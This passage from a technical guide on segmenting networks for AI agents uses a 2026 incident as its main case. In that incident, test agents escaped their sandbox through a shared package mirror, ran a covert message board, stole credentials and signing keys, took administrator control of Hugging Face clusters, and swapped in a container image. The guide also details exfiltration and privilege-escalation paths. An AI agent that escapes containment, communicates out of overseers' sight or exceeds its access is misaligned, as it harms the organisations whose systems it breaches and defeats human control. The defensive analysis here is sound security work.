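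Every difference between the drawing, the configuration and the results then needs an explanation. Traffic that gets through when the configuration appears to forbid it is the most worrying, since it suggests that a boundary the company relies on isn't working. The plugin may not enforce policies, the pod may use host networking, or the connection may have started before the policy did, as some plugins leave existing connections open when the rules change. If an intended connection fails, either something is broken or the drawing is out of date.

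The most common difference is probably an unplanned connection that works. Before closing it, the operator should check whether an occasional job depends on it. If nobody can say what it is for after a reasonable search, that is a good reason to close it.

### The example company's map

Suppose the company has cleaned up the document reader's variables but has no network policies. It also runs an MCP server that gives staff assistants access to calendars. The deployment agent has its own account with a language-model provider, so it doesn't need the document reader's model service. An engineer tests the following connections, among others.

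| From | To | Intended? | Can connect? | Will be accepted? | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document reader | Summary database | Yes | Yes | Yes, to add summaries | Works as planned |
| Document reader | Model service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Works as planned |
| Document reader | Deployment agent | No | Yes | Yes, for any request | The deployment agent accepts everything from the internal network |
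| Document reader | Calendar server | No | Yes | No, error 401 | The reader has no token for it |
| Document reader | Kubernetes API | No | Yes | Only for basic version information | The clean-up removed the service account token |
| Document reader | Cloud metadata | No | Yes | Yes, and it returns credentials | Nobody blocked the address |
| Deployment agent | Document reader | No | No | Not applicable | The reader has no open ports |
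| Deployment agent | Model service | No | Yes | Yes | The service adds the key for any caller |

The document reader can connect to everything the engineer tried, which is normal for a cluster without network policies. The column for accepted requests is more useful for deciding what to fix first. Restricting access to the deployment agent and the cloud metadata address is urgent, because a compromised document reader could use either immediately.

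The calendar server is less urgent but still worth closing off. Only its login check protects it from the document reader, and that protection fails if a token leaks or the check has a flaw.

The last row is a side effect of the clean-up. The new model service keeps the key out of the document reader but doesn't check who is calling, so any pod in the cluster can now use the language model at the company's expense. Before the change, a pod needed the key to do that.

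The table covers only direct connections. The document reader would probably get a login error from the company's live systems, but it can still change them through the deployment agent. The company therefore also has to check what the receiver of each accepted connection can do.

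## Estimating the damage one compromised agent can do

An engineer can redraw the example company's reachability table as a graph to follow every route out of an agent, however many steps it takes.

### From a table to a graph

A directed graph consists of points, called nodes, and one-way arrows between them, called edges. Here the nodes are agents, services and other systems. An edge runs from A to B only if A can connect to B and B will accept something harmful from A.

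The document reader has no edge to the calendar server, because the server rejects its requests. It also has no edge to the Kubernetes API, because the basic version information it can get there does little harm. It does have an edge to the summary database. The company intended that connection, but a compromised reader could use it to fill the database with false summaries.

An agent's blast radius is the set of all nodes an intruder could reach from it along such edges, in any number of steps. To find it, an engineer lists the nodes the agent has edges to, adds the nodes those have edges to, and continues until there are no new nodes to add.

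Counting nodes treats a calendar and a payment system as equals. For a weighted blast radius, the operator gives each node b a value v(b) and adds up the values:

W(a) = Σ v(b), over every node b in the blast radius of agent a

The values can be money, customer records or rough scores, as long as they all use the same scale. The scores below are invented and assume that the credentials from the cloud metadata address give access to all the company's storage.

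| Node | How a compromised document reader gets there | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers' documents | With its own storage credential | 4 |
| Summary database, adding only | With its own database account | 5 |
| Model service | Directly, since the service accepts any caller | 1 |
| Deployment agent | Directly, since the agent accepts any request | 0 |
| Live systems | Through the deployment agent | 100 |
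| Cloud metadata | Directly, since nobody blocked the address | 0 |
| The rest of the cloud storage | With credentials from the metadata address | 40 |

The total is 150. The deployment agent and the metadata address score zero because in this example they matter only as routes to something else. An engineer who added up only the direct connections would get 10 and see nothing urgent. Fixing the deployment agent's access check removes 100 from the total, and blocking the metadata address removes another 40. The remaining 10 is the damage the reader could do with roughly the access its job requires.

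The database's score covers only false summaries. An intruder with an administrator's account could do much more damage by deleting all the data. When the damage depends this much on the level of access, drawing one system as several nodes helps, such as "add to the database" and "administer the database".

### Twelve agents and a shared service

Suppose a company runs 12 agents on one flat network, where each agent can connect to all the others and might accept something harmful from them. Each agent can reach 11 others, which makes 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs. The order matters because A may be able to reach B even if B can't reach A. If the company splits the agents into four isolated groups of three, each agent can reach only two others, and the number of pairs falls to 12 × 2 = 24.

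These numbers describe what is possible. To roughly estimate what is likely, suppose an attack over a direct connection has a 10% chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration. On average, the first compromised agent then directly compromises 11 × 0.1 = 1.1 others in the flat network and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 in the groups.

Dividing the agents into groups helps even more when onward spread is included. If every newly compromised agent also tries each remaining agent once, the averages become about 3.1 in the flat network and 0.22 in the groups. The ratio between them grows from 5.5 to about 14, because a chain of compromises inside a group of three can reach at most two other agents.

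Now suppose the company adds one service that all 12 agents can write to and read from, such as a package cache. A compromised agent in one group stores a malicious package there, and an agent in another group installs it, without any direct connection between the two. Every agent can again reach the 11 others, in two steps through the cache.

The cache reconnects the 108 pairs of agents that the groups had separated. Because the graph has only 48 edges (24 between agents, 12 into the cache and 12 out of it), a diagram makes the network look much better divided than it is.

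If each agent that reads the cache has a 10% chance of being compromised, the expected number of compromises is about 1.3, slightly worse than the 1.1 direct compromises in the flat network. Writing to the cache always works because the agents have permission to do it. The nine agents in other groups add 0.9 to the total. The two in the same group face a direct attack as well as the cache, so each has a 19% chance of being compromised, and together they add about 0.4.

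In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, test containers had no direct access to the internet but could reach shared services that did. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI warns that such services can provide "transitive paths" out of an environment.

### What the averages leave out

The calculation treats each connection as an independent chance of compromise, but 12 agents built from the same image probably share the same flaws. Suppose the 10% is instead the chance that all of them have the same exploitable flaw. The flat network's average loss is still 1.1 agents, but the chance of losing all 11 other agents to direct attacks rises from one in 100 billion to 10%. An operator who looked only at the average would miss this difference.

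An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt over a connection has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 22 attempts will succeed about 90% of the time. Delinea, which sells credential-management software, reports in *Every credential was a read* (2026) that most of the roughly 17,600 actions recovered from the Hugging Face intrusion failed.

Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed when the outcome depends partly on luck, as when an attacker tries to persuade a language model, but they don't help against a check that correctly rejects every request without a valid credential. The full blast radius assumes that every edge will eventually work, so it is a safer basis for planning than an average.

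Stolen credentials can add edges to the graph during an attack. The document reader may have no edge to a payment system until it finds the system's password in a shared folder. The engineer should therefore collect the credentials stored on every node in the blast radius, add the edges that they open, and repeat the calculation until nothing changes. For a service open to the internet, the new edge can start at the attacker's own computer.

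Averages also hide differences in value. Suppose one of the 12 agents is a deployment agent worth 100 and the others are worth 1 each. In the flat network, each of the other agents has a weighted blast radius of 110. After the split, this falls to 2 for nine of them, but only to 101 for the two in the deployment agent's group.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion of July 9 to 13, 2026 is a useful test of this method because Hugging Face and OpenAI both described it in detail. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew which model was behind the attack. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, gives a full timeline of how the agents got in and moved between systems. OpenAI's technical report covers the same days from the attacking side.

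Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* also provides some outside evidence. It describes how investigators used pieces of code that the agents had left in public web links to reassemble more than 80,000 programs, including one that scanned Hugging Face's internal network. Hugging Face confirmed that the programs matched what it had found itself.

By July 9, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment through a flaw in a package mirror. They took over a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as an outside base. They had no connection to Hugging Face's internal network, but anyone with an account could upload datasets, which Hugging Face's workers then processed. On July 10, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that those users' accounts could write to the platform.

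The agents' pace increased once they got inside. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, lists 1,135 actions on July 10 and 7,677 on July 11. The July 11 actions made up 44% of the whole campaign.

### From an uploaded file to the host

On July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker return some of its own files as if they were data. One file contained the worker's environment variables, which Delinea says included cloud keys and a password for an internal database that had no expiry date. The agent hadn't yet run any code on the worker. A list of approved web addresses had already blocked an attempt to make the worker fetch the cloud metadata, but it didn't cover the worker's own files.

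The agents then used a different flaw in the dataset processing to run their own commands on 41 workers, by OpenAI's count. Those workers all processed datasets in the same way, so a method that worked on one was likely to work on the next. This is the correlated case from the 12-agent example, and assuming an independent 10% chance of compromise for each worker would have badly underestimated the damage.

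From a worker, the agents could request the cloud metadata directly. The response contained temporary credentials for the node (the machine running the worker), which the agents could use to authenticate to Kubernetes as that node. This gave them more access than the worker had, but still not much. One agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, could read information about the node and its pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's stored secrets.

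The agent that carried out most of the intrusion used an unreleased research model. According to Delinea, it got around that refusal by using the node's identity to request tokens for a storage driver, a program that connects pods to their disks. The driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. At 19:53 UTC, according to noze, the agent created a pod with access to the host's files and gained full control of the machine.

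The node's narrow permissions prevented it from reading the secrets directly, but a longer path to them remained through the storage driver. An engineer who checked only what the node could read directly would have thought the secrets were safe.

Six minutes later, the agent logged in to the internal database with the password from the worker's environment. Hugging Face's logs showed no changes to the database and no bulk copying.

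### From one cluster to several

That evening, the agent read the cluster's stored secrets. A single entry contained 136 keys, and Hugging Face identified this one read as the source of everything that followed that day and the next. The agents also took credentials from workers' environments and from the cloud metadata, so 136 isn't the total for the intrusion.

One of the 136 was a key for Hugging Face's VPN, a private network that lets distant machines connect as if they were inside the company. Tailscale (2026), which makes the VPN software, says the key was reusable and was meant for adding machines for automated testing. The agent copied it to outside sandboxes and enrolled 181 devices over several days, each with all the access of a testing machine. OpenAI reports that agents used the VPN to get around the network protections on Hugging Face's code repositories.

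Those 181 devices show why the graph has to include stolen credentials. The theft gave a rented container elsewhere on the internet a connection to the repositories, although Hugging Face hadn't changed its network.

Another stolen credential belonged to a connector, a tool that manages access to many clusters. OpenAI says the agent used the credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. Hugging Face had given the connector full administrator rights and used the same credential for several clusters. In a graph, the credential has an edge to every cluster that accepts it.

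Published accounts differ on how far the access spread. Delinea says the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second and reached most of the others that accepted the credential. OpenAI's summary lists administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a pod with access to the host's files in another, but OpenAI also says the agents went from running code in one worker pod to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. It is therefore well established that the access spread between clusters, though the exact number of clusters is uncertain.

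The secrets also included a key for signing identity tokens. The agents could use it to issue themselves new tokens that Hugging Face's services would accept as genuine. Hugging Face had to replace the key, because if it had only cancelled individual tokens, the agents could have made more.

### Where the spread stopped

Narrower permissions and network restrictions stopped several attempts. Delinea lists 84 refused operations against Hugging Face's credential store and cluster keys. The node's cloud permissions also disallowed every change the agents tried to make through the cloud provider. The destructive requests were dry runs, which only check whether an action would be allowed. Under looser permissions, they would have caused no immediate harm, but the agents would have learned what they could destroy.

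The agents could not reach the production database behind Hugging Face's main site. Two connection attempts timed out because the database accepted connections only over a private link and from approved addresses, so a stolen password would not have helped from the agents' position. Execution policies also blocked an attempt to take over the system that builds Hugging Face's software. The agents did start an automated job from one code repository and make it send a network signal, according to OpenAI, but none of their code changes reached a release.

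Delinea concludes that permissions limited the damage while Hugging Face's staff were still working out what was happening. Delinea sells products that restrict credentials, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the refusals it lists come from Hugging Face's own timeline. The refusals also support the more modest claim that operators can remove an edge from the graph by blocking the connection or by making the receiver refuse requests. Both methods worked here against an attacker that tried thousands of actions.

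The actual damage was much smaller than the blast radius. The agents took five datasets containing solutions to hacking exercises, downloaded four private code repositories and searched the company's internal Slack messages. An intruder with the same administrator rights who wanted to cause harm could have shut down or altered anything running on those clusters, so the damage from one intrusion is a poor estimate of what another could do.

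### Would the graph have predicted it?

Hugging Face couldn't have mapped the step from an uploaded dataset to a worker, because it didn't know about the flaws in its dataset processing. Most of the later steps were visible in its configuration: workers could request the cloud metadata, the storage driver could create pods anywhere, and several clusters accepted the connector's credential. An engineer who assumed one worker was compromised and followed the credentials from there could have found a route to several clusters without knowing how the intruder would get in.

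Different teams often own the systems along such a route. Delinea argues that each weakness was familiar and survivable by itself, and that finding a sequence that joined them used to take an attacker the most effort. Only 271 of the roughly 17,600 actions belonged to the phases that moved through Hugging Face's internal systems. An agent can fail thousands of times and still find those few steps, so a defender who assesses each weakness separately will tend to underestimate it.

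It is harder to say which single change would have contained the intrusion. Delinea favours blocking pods from the cloud metadata address, which Hugging Face has since done. In Delinea's account, the node credentials from that address gave access to the storage driver, and through it to the 136 keys and the connector. OpenAI reports instead that the agent read the connector's secret with a compromised worker's own service account token. If so, the agent may have had a second route to the other clusters that didn't depend on the metadata address. Engineers therefore have to recalculate the blast radius after removing an edge, because the same systems may still be reachable by another path.

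## Dividing the network so that agents cannot reach each other

The document reader's connections to the deployment agent and the cloud metadata address accounted for 140 of the 150 points in its weighted blast radius, and it needs neither for its work. Segmentation removes unneeded connections by dividing the network so that only listed ones are possible. It helps even when the receiver would accept the request, as the deployment agent did.

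### The order of work

An operator with several agents can work in this order:

1. Group the workloads by task and by trust. The document reader takes in text from outsiders and the deployment agent can change live systems, so they belong in different groups even if one team runs both.
2. Separate the agents from the tool servers, and both from the sandboxes where agents run code.
3. Deny all inbound and outbound traffic in every group.
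4. Allow only the connections that each workload needs, using the drawing of intended connections.
5. Block the cloud metadata address and the host machines' addresses, if possible with rules that later exceptions can't override.

It's easy to forget to separate an agent from its code sandbox, because the two often share a container. The agent's main program needs network access to call a language model, but a sandboxed script that adds up a column of figures needs none.

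Restricting traffic in both directions helps when somebody makes a mistake. If a colleague adds a new agent next month and forgets to restrict what it sends, the deployment agent's inbound rules will still block it.

Denying all traffic on a live system before allowing the connections agents need would stop every agent from working. AWS's *Use Network Policies with EKS Auto Mode*, a guide to one form of Amazon's Kubernetes service, recommends testing policies on a separate cluster with the same network layout and outside services as the live one.

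Blocking the metadata address can also break programs that get their cloud credentials from it. AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies* warns about this, and adds that pods using either of Amazon's two systems for giving a pod its own cloud identity don't need the address. The operator should move any other pods to one of those systems before blocking the address.

### One network per agent, task, team or customer

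Dividing the 12 example agents into groups of three greatly reduced the possible spread. Smaller groups usually limit it further, but they take more work to run.

| One segment for each | What a compromised agent can still reach | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Its tools and shared services, but no other agent | Agents that work together need exceptions |
| Task | The containers working on the same task | Software has to create and remove containers and rules for every task |
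| Team | All the team's agents, including powerful ones | Little work, but weak protection within the team |
| Customer | All the agents working for that customer | Separate copies of many services |

Giving each agent its own segment takes less configuration in Kubernetes than in Docker. If all 12 agents need the same three services, a single Kubernetes policy can cover them all by listing only those services as allowed destinations. In Docker, the operator would have to create 12 networks and attach the shared services to each one. In either system, an agent that works for several customers can still carry data from one job to the next.

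Giving each task its own segment solves that problem if every task starts with a fresh container. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, does this for its test runs. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* says that a sandbox can by default reach only the cluster's DNS and the other pods in the same run. The standard setting lets a task's own definition open internet access, while the strict setting allows only the configuration for the whole set of tests to do so. If that configuration lists no destinations, the strict setting also refuses any task that asks for internet access. The strict setting seems better for tasks written by outsiders, because the standard one would let them choose their own restrictions.

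Fresh containers take time to start. AWS Labs' *Agent Sandbox on EKS*, a ready-made setup for Amazon's service, gives a delay of 60 to 90 seconds for the first strongly isolated pod on each machine. Google Cloud keeps a pool of sandboxes running and can usually assign one in under a second, but the operator has to run idle containers.

Most companies will need a mixture. It makes sense to separate customers first, give each powerful agent its own segment, and use a new sandbox for every task that runs code. Low-risk agents on the same team can share a segment if they need to contact each other.

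### How a Kubernetes network policy works

A Kubernetes network policy selects pods by their labels, short tags such as "app: document-reader". An empty selector covers every pod in the policy's namespace. Once a policy selects a pod for inbound or outbound traffic, the pod's connections in that direction are blocked unless at least one policy allows them. Replies to an allowed connection get through automatically.

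A default-deny policy has an empty pod selector, covers both ingress and egress, and lists no allowed connections. It applies to only one namespace, and Kubernetes has no standard network policy that applies to all of them, so the operator must add a default-deny policy to each new namespace. The policy also blocks DNS, so agents that find services by name will stop working until another policy allows DNS traffic.

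Allowed connections add up, and these policies have no deny rules, so adding a stricter policy never removes a connection that another policy allows.

An extra hyphen can greatly widen a rule in a Kubernetes network policy. An entry that combines a namespace label with a pod label matches only pods with that pod label in namespaces with that namespace label. If a hyphen splits the two labels into separate entries, the rule matches every pod in those namespaces, plus all pods with the pod label in the policy's own namespace. Kubernetes accepts both versions, and `kubectl describe` shows how it parsed the policy.

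Even a network plugin that enforces policies may not apply a new one immediately. Kubernetes doesn't report when the plugin has started enforcing a policy, and a pod that starts too early may be unprotected for a while. A default-deny policy is also guaranteed to block only TCP, UDP and SCTP traffic. Other traffic, such as ping messages, may still get through, depending on the plugin.

Blocking traffic between a pod and its host is harder because the standard rules always allow it. Protecting the host requires a plugin with additional controls or a firewall on the host itself.

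### Rules by domain name

Standard policies identify systems outside the cluster by IP address. This works for a company's own server with a fixed address, but a language-model provider may change its addresses at any time. An operator who tries to track the changes will end up with either a broken agent or a very broad range of allowed addresses.

Some network plugins, such as the widely used Cilium, accept domain names instead. Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* explains how this works. When an agent looks up the model provider's name, a proxy intercepts the DNS request. If the policy permits the lookup, the proxy forwards it to the cluster's DNS server and records the addresses in the response. Cilium then lets the agent connect to those addresses if a separate rule allows connections to that name.

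The plugin ultimately filters by address, so it can't separate two services that share one. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* warns that Google's APIs all share a range of addresses, so allowing one also allows the others. An operator who opens a path to a language model on Google Cloud may also open a path to Google's storage service, where an attacker can rent space. A private connection to the model reduces this risk.

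Open DNS is another gap. Google's domain rules restrict connections but not lookups, so a pod can still look up any name. An attacker who owns a domain also controls the server that answers lookups for it, so malicious code can send out stolen text by putting it in the names it looks up under that domain. The cluster's DNS server forwards the lookups, and the text reaches the attacker without any direct connection from the agent. This route is slow, but it is fast enough to steal something short, such as a password.

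Both Cilium and Amazon's domain-name feature can refuse lookups of unlisted names. In Cilium, the operator has to list the names, because a rule containing only an asterisk permits every lookup. Cilium recommends accepting DNS answers only from the cluster's own DNS service. If an attacker's DNS server could answer a lookup of the model provider's name, it could add the attacker's address to the allowed list.

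### A policy for one agent

The example company's staff assistants use the calendar server. Suppose the company puts that server behind an agent gateway, a service that authenticates, authorises and logs calls from agents to tools. Each assistant now needs only DNS, the gateway and an outside language model. This Cilium policy allows those three:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
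metadata:
  name: staff-assistant
  namespace: assistants
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: staff-assistant
  ingress:
  - {}
  egress:
  - toPorts:
    - ports:
      - protocol: ANY
        port: "53"
      rules:
        dns:
        - matchName: "agent-gateway.gateway.svc.cluster.local"
        - matchName: "model.example.com"
    toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        "k8s:k8s-app": kube-dns
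        "k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace": kube-system
  - toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        "k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace": gateway
        "k8s:app": agent-gateway
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "8080"
        protocol: TCP
  - toFQDNs:
    - matchName: "model.example.com"
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "443"
        protocol: TCP
```

The selector at the top applies the policy to the assistants. The empty rule under "ingress" blocks inbound connections because, according to Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies*, an empty rule turns on default deny without allowing anything. Anyone used to standard Kubernetes policies could misread this, since the same two lines there allow every inbound connection.

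The first outbound rule lets the assistants query the cluster's DNS server for only two names. The next allows connections to the gateway, which the policy identifies by labels because Cilium's domain rules are meant for systems outside the cluster. Port 8080 is the port the gateway's own pods listen on. If the gateway has inbound rules, they must also allow connections from the assistants. The last rule allows HTTPS connections to the model provider.

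Everything else, including other agents, the Kubernetes API and the cloud metadata address, is blocked unless another policy allows it. The assistants also can't open connections to their host, although Cilium by default still lets the host connect to them.

The DNS rule can make lookups fail even for allowed names. Pods usually try a name with the cluster's own suffixes added before they try it as written. The proxy refuses those longer names because they aren't on the list, and some small container images, such as those based on Alpine Linux, then stop without trying the original name. Cilium suggests changing the pod setting ndots, which controls when the suffixes come first. A value of 1 works here because both names are already complete.

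If the company writes a similar policy for the document reader, allowing only DNS, storage, the model service and the summary database, the reader's weighted blast radius falls from 150 to 10.

### Why a stronger sandbox doesn't replace segmentation

Stronger sandboxes make a container escape harder. gVisor places its own kernel-like program between the container and the host's kernel. Kata Containers runs each pod in a lightweight virtual machine with a separate kernel. Kata can use Firecracker, a program that runs microVMs. These virtual machines have very few features, which leaves less for an attacker to exploit.

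None of these tools controls which systems the code inside may contact, so none would have stopped the document reader's request to the deployment agent.

A network policy can't stop code from exploiting the kernel to escape its container. An escape can also defeat the segmentation, because the network plugin enforces a pod's rules on the host. Code that controls the host may be able to change those rules or send traffic as the host instead of the pod. Even a virtual machine shouldn't be the only boundary, because an AI agent escaped from ordinary virtual machines in 2026 tests described in Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026).

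AWS Labs treats kernel isolation and outbound network rules as separate guarantees and lets operators install each on its own. Agents that run code written by a model need both. For an agent that can only call a few fixed tools, network rules are probably the better place to start, because an attacker who controls its model can misuse its tools' network connections without running any code.

### Podala Narasimha's reference architecture

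*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) combines these controls in a design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. The design assumes that an attacker fully controls a compromised agent. It has seven technical layers, including one for the network and one for isolating code. Other layers, such as identity and the agent gateway, limit what an agent can do over a permitted connection.

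The network layer denies all traffic for agents and sandboxes by default, then allows each agent to contact DNS, the gateway and a named model endpoint. The agent has no route to the Kubernetes API, so if compromised, it couldn't use a stolen API token from its own pod. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the necessary credentials and make changes to the cluster for the agent.

Code sandboxes are in their own namespace and normally have no outside access. If a task needs the internet, a person has to approve the access, and the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it. The sample sandbox uses gVisor and has no service account token. Its code runs without administrator rights and can't change the system's files. Limits on memory and processing power prevent one job from using all of the machine's resources.

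Each session gets a new sandbox. Podala Narasimha warns that a sandbox reused for several users can pass contamination from one session to another. The concern is realistic, since Eykholt and colleagues found data persisting between containers in a commercial product.

The architecture's sample network policy lets agents look up any domain name. The staff assistants' policy is stricter and prevents stolen data from leaving through DNS. Both policies leave the model endpoint open, so a compromised agent can still send the model provider whatever it has read.

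Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of attack success or overhead, and evaluates the design with four imagined attacks and a table matching threats to controls. In one attack, a malicious script looks for a token and tries to exploit the kernel. It finds no token, has to get through gVisor or a virtual machine before it can attack the host's kernel, and can't download more tools or send its results anywhere. This outcome is plausible because the barriers work in different ways, but the example doesn't establish how often they would hold. Podala Narasimha proposes testing each control with the layers above it turned off, which would show whether the barriers are as independent as the design assumes.

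### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide

Podala Narasimha also compares Amazon's EKS, Microsoft's AKS and Google's GKE, the three largest managed Kubernetes services. The table combines that comparison with the providers' documentation.

| | Amazon EKS | Microsoft AKS | Google GKE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger sandbox | The customer installs gVisor or Kata | Managed Kata virtual machines | Managed gVisor sandboxes |
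| Outbound rules by domain name | Built in on Auto Mode machines only | Paid add-on that requires Cilium | Built in on clusters with Google's Dataplane V2 network |
| A limit to plan for | Auto Mode doesn't support gVisor | Pods may slow down above 1,000 requests per second | One policy can cover at most 50 addresses |

Podala Narasimha considers sandboxing the largest gap between the services. Google's offering is the most complete, while Amazon's customers have to install and update the sandbox software themselves. An out-of-date sandbox may contain flaws that attackers already know about.

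Amazon's own network plugin can now filter by domain name on some EKS clusters, although the paper says it can't. *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (AWS, December 2025) announced the domain-name rules, which work only on machines that Amazon launches and manages through Auto Mode. AWS Labs notes that Auto Mode doesn't support gVisor, so a customer who wants both gVisor and domain-name rules still needs standard EKS with Cilium or a separate proxy.

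Clusters can mix the two kinds of machine. According to AWS, the domain-name rules have no effect on pods running on the other machines.

The Microsoft filter doesn't accept the names of services inside the cluster, so the operator has to use labels for the gateway. These differences don't change which connections an agent should have, so a company with clusters in several clouds can keep one list of intended connections and translate it for each provider.

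### How the boundaries fail

Kubernetes can accept a correct policy that has no effect on some pods. According to AWS, Amazon's plugin doesn't apply policies to pods on Windows machines or to standalone pods, which no other Kubernetes object owns. An orchestrator that creates a standalone pod for every job could therefore produce workers with no restrictions, even though the policy's selector matches them. Amazon also accepts a domain-name policy and a standard policy with the same name in one namespace, but may not enforce either correctly.

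Labels cause failures that are harder to notice. A rule that allows traffic from every pod labelled "team: operations" may be safe while the team runs two monitoring programs, but not once the team adds an agent that reads outside documents and gives it the same label, copied from an old file. Labels for network access should describe a specific job, such as "calls-deployment-agent", so that nobody adds them by habit.

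Whoever can change a pod's labels can also change its network access. Kubernetes' *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* shows how access depends on labels, using two teams' sandboxes. One can download code from GitHub, and the other can't until the operator adds a rule for its label. Each sandbox also has its own service account, but deleting both accounts would not change either sandbox's network access. An agent that can create or relabel pods could therefore give a pod another team's access.

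According to Microsoft's *Configure Azure CNI Powered by Cilium in Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)*, network policies in this setup don't apply to pods that use host networking, so it's safer to prevent these pods from starting. Kubernetes' Agent Sandbox project supplies a rule that makes the cluster reject any sandbox that uses host networking or doesn't use gVisor.

Operators also forget IPv6, the newer of the two internet address systems. They may allow all outside addresses except the metadata address, but write that exception only for IPv4. Docker's default rules for agent sandboxes are a useful model because they block private, local and metadata ranges in both systems. However, a hostname that the operator has explicitly allowed skips those checks, so an allowed name that resolves to a private address could still expose an internal service.

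On Amazon's service, a cluster uses either IPv4 or IPv6 for its pods and ignores rules written for the other. An operator can give IPv6 pods an extra network interface for reaching IPv4 systems, but Amazon's plugin applies no policies to that interface. Tests that use only IPv6 would not detect this gap.

Exceptions accumulate even when every rule works as intended. An engineer might open access to a package registry to fix an urgent problem, and two years later others may be afraid to remove it. Standard Kubernetes policies make this worse because new rules can only add access. AWS recommends regular reviews and exact domain names. A broad pattern such as *.amazonaws.com covers many services, including storage that an attacker can rent.

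Exceptions are much easier to review if each has an owner, a reason and an end date. On that date, the owner has to justify keeping the connection, and the operator closes it if the owner doesn't answer. Some destinations should never become exceptions. Cilium has deny rules that override its allow rules, and Amazon's cluster-wide policies can block traffic before the rules in any namespace apply. The metadata address and the deployment agent's interface are good candidates for such a block. Only the engineers' tools should be able to call the deployment agent.

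## Securing the services that many agents share

After the network changes, the example company's document reader has no route to another agent, but it can still add to the summary database. Suppose the company now lets its staff assistants read the summaries through the agent gateway to answer questions about suppliers. A malicious PDF can make the document reader save a summary that contains instructions, and every assistant that looks up that supplier will read them, all through connections the company approved.

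### How a permitted service joins separated agents

A network policy controls which systems may connect, but not what happens to the data they exchange. If one agent writes to a service and another reads from it, the service can carry data from the first to the second, even if they run at different times. The package cache in the 12-agent example is one such service.

A service can also make requests on an agent's behalf. For example, a package mirror may download a package from the internet when an agent requests one that the mirror doesn't have. If the agent can choose the download address, it can use the mirror to reach any site or internal system that the mirror can reach. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. The agent's network rules don't block these requests, because the connection starts at the mirror.

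The company's model service has a similar weakness if callers can choose where it sends their requests. It should always send them to the language-model provider's fixed address.

### OpenAI's package repository

In spring 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents in separate containers. Many of the agents had no direct internet access but could install software from OpenAI's self-hosted instance of Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog. According to OpenAI's technical report, many runs (each one agent's attempt at one task) used the same Artifactory credential.

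On May 8, an agent working on a spreadsheet task couldn't reach the Google Drive files it needed. It tried to get outside through Artifactory and failed, but the attempt left a file in the repository. On May 12, an agent that was missing a protein database file reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By May 13, other agents were finding notes like this and adding their own.

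The agents wrote and read the notes on this message board with the credential that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, so they didn't need to exploit a vulnerability. Artifactory couldn't have kept one run's files from another by checking credentials, because all the runs had the same one.

The notes then helped agents exploit flaws in Artifactory itself. On May 26, agents used information from the board to make Artifactory send internet requests for them. A month later, agents found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials and used it to turn the shared credential into administrator access. They installed add-ons that let them run their own commands on the server. JFrog has since released fixes (Willison, 2026), but no software update would have prevented the first notes.

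### How the message board came back

The agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable late on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day and had a rebuilt version running on July 6. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of requests that agents could make. The rebuild erased the message board, which the leaders of the response didn't yet know about. OpenAI describes the erasure as a side effect.

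Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names. The rebuilt repository let them create folders without logging in, so removing the shared credential didn't prevent this.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how the new board started. An agent created test folders while looking for a way to cheat on its task. About seven hours later, it found that other agents could read the folder names, and it used one to ask for help. This gap probably explains why OpenAI dates the board to 16:01 UTC on July 8, while METR puts the first message at about 23:00. Three hours after that message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

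Agents could create folders with only the permissions they needed to install packages. Some agents had already found a way to communicate without creating anything directly. They requested web pages with made-up names through Artifactory, which stored the names in its cache, where other agents could see them. Agents also noticed one another through the ordinary package downloads listed there. Blocking uploads would therefore not have stopped agents from communicating as long as they could browse a record of each other's requests.

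The board also let work continue after a run ended. The agent that started it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that agent then coordinated hundreds of others.

Training may be another reason the board returned so quickly. The agents that rebuilt it came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and erasing the repository couldn't undo that training.

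On July 9, one of these agents gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the agent's own connections, but Artifactory still had a path to the internet, so the agent exploited Artifactory and got out through it.

### What agents left for later runs

Agents also tried to use Artifactory to change what other containers ran. On July 9, they exploited a flaw in its cache to store an altered container image under the name of a trusted one. Any container that requested the trusted image could then have received the altered version. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that anything ran the altered image.

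On July 13, agents ran code inside Artifactory and stole the key it used to sign access tokens.

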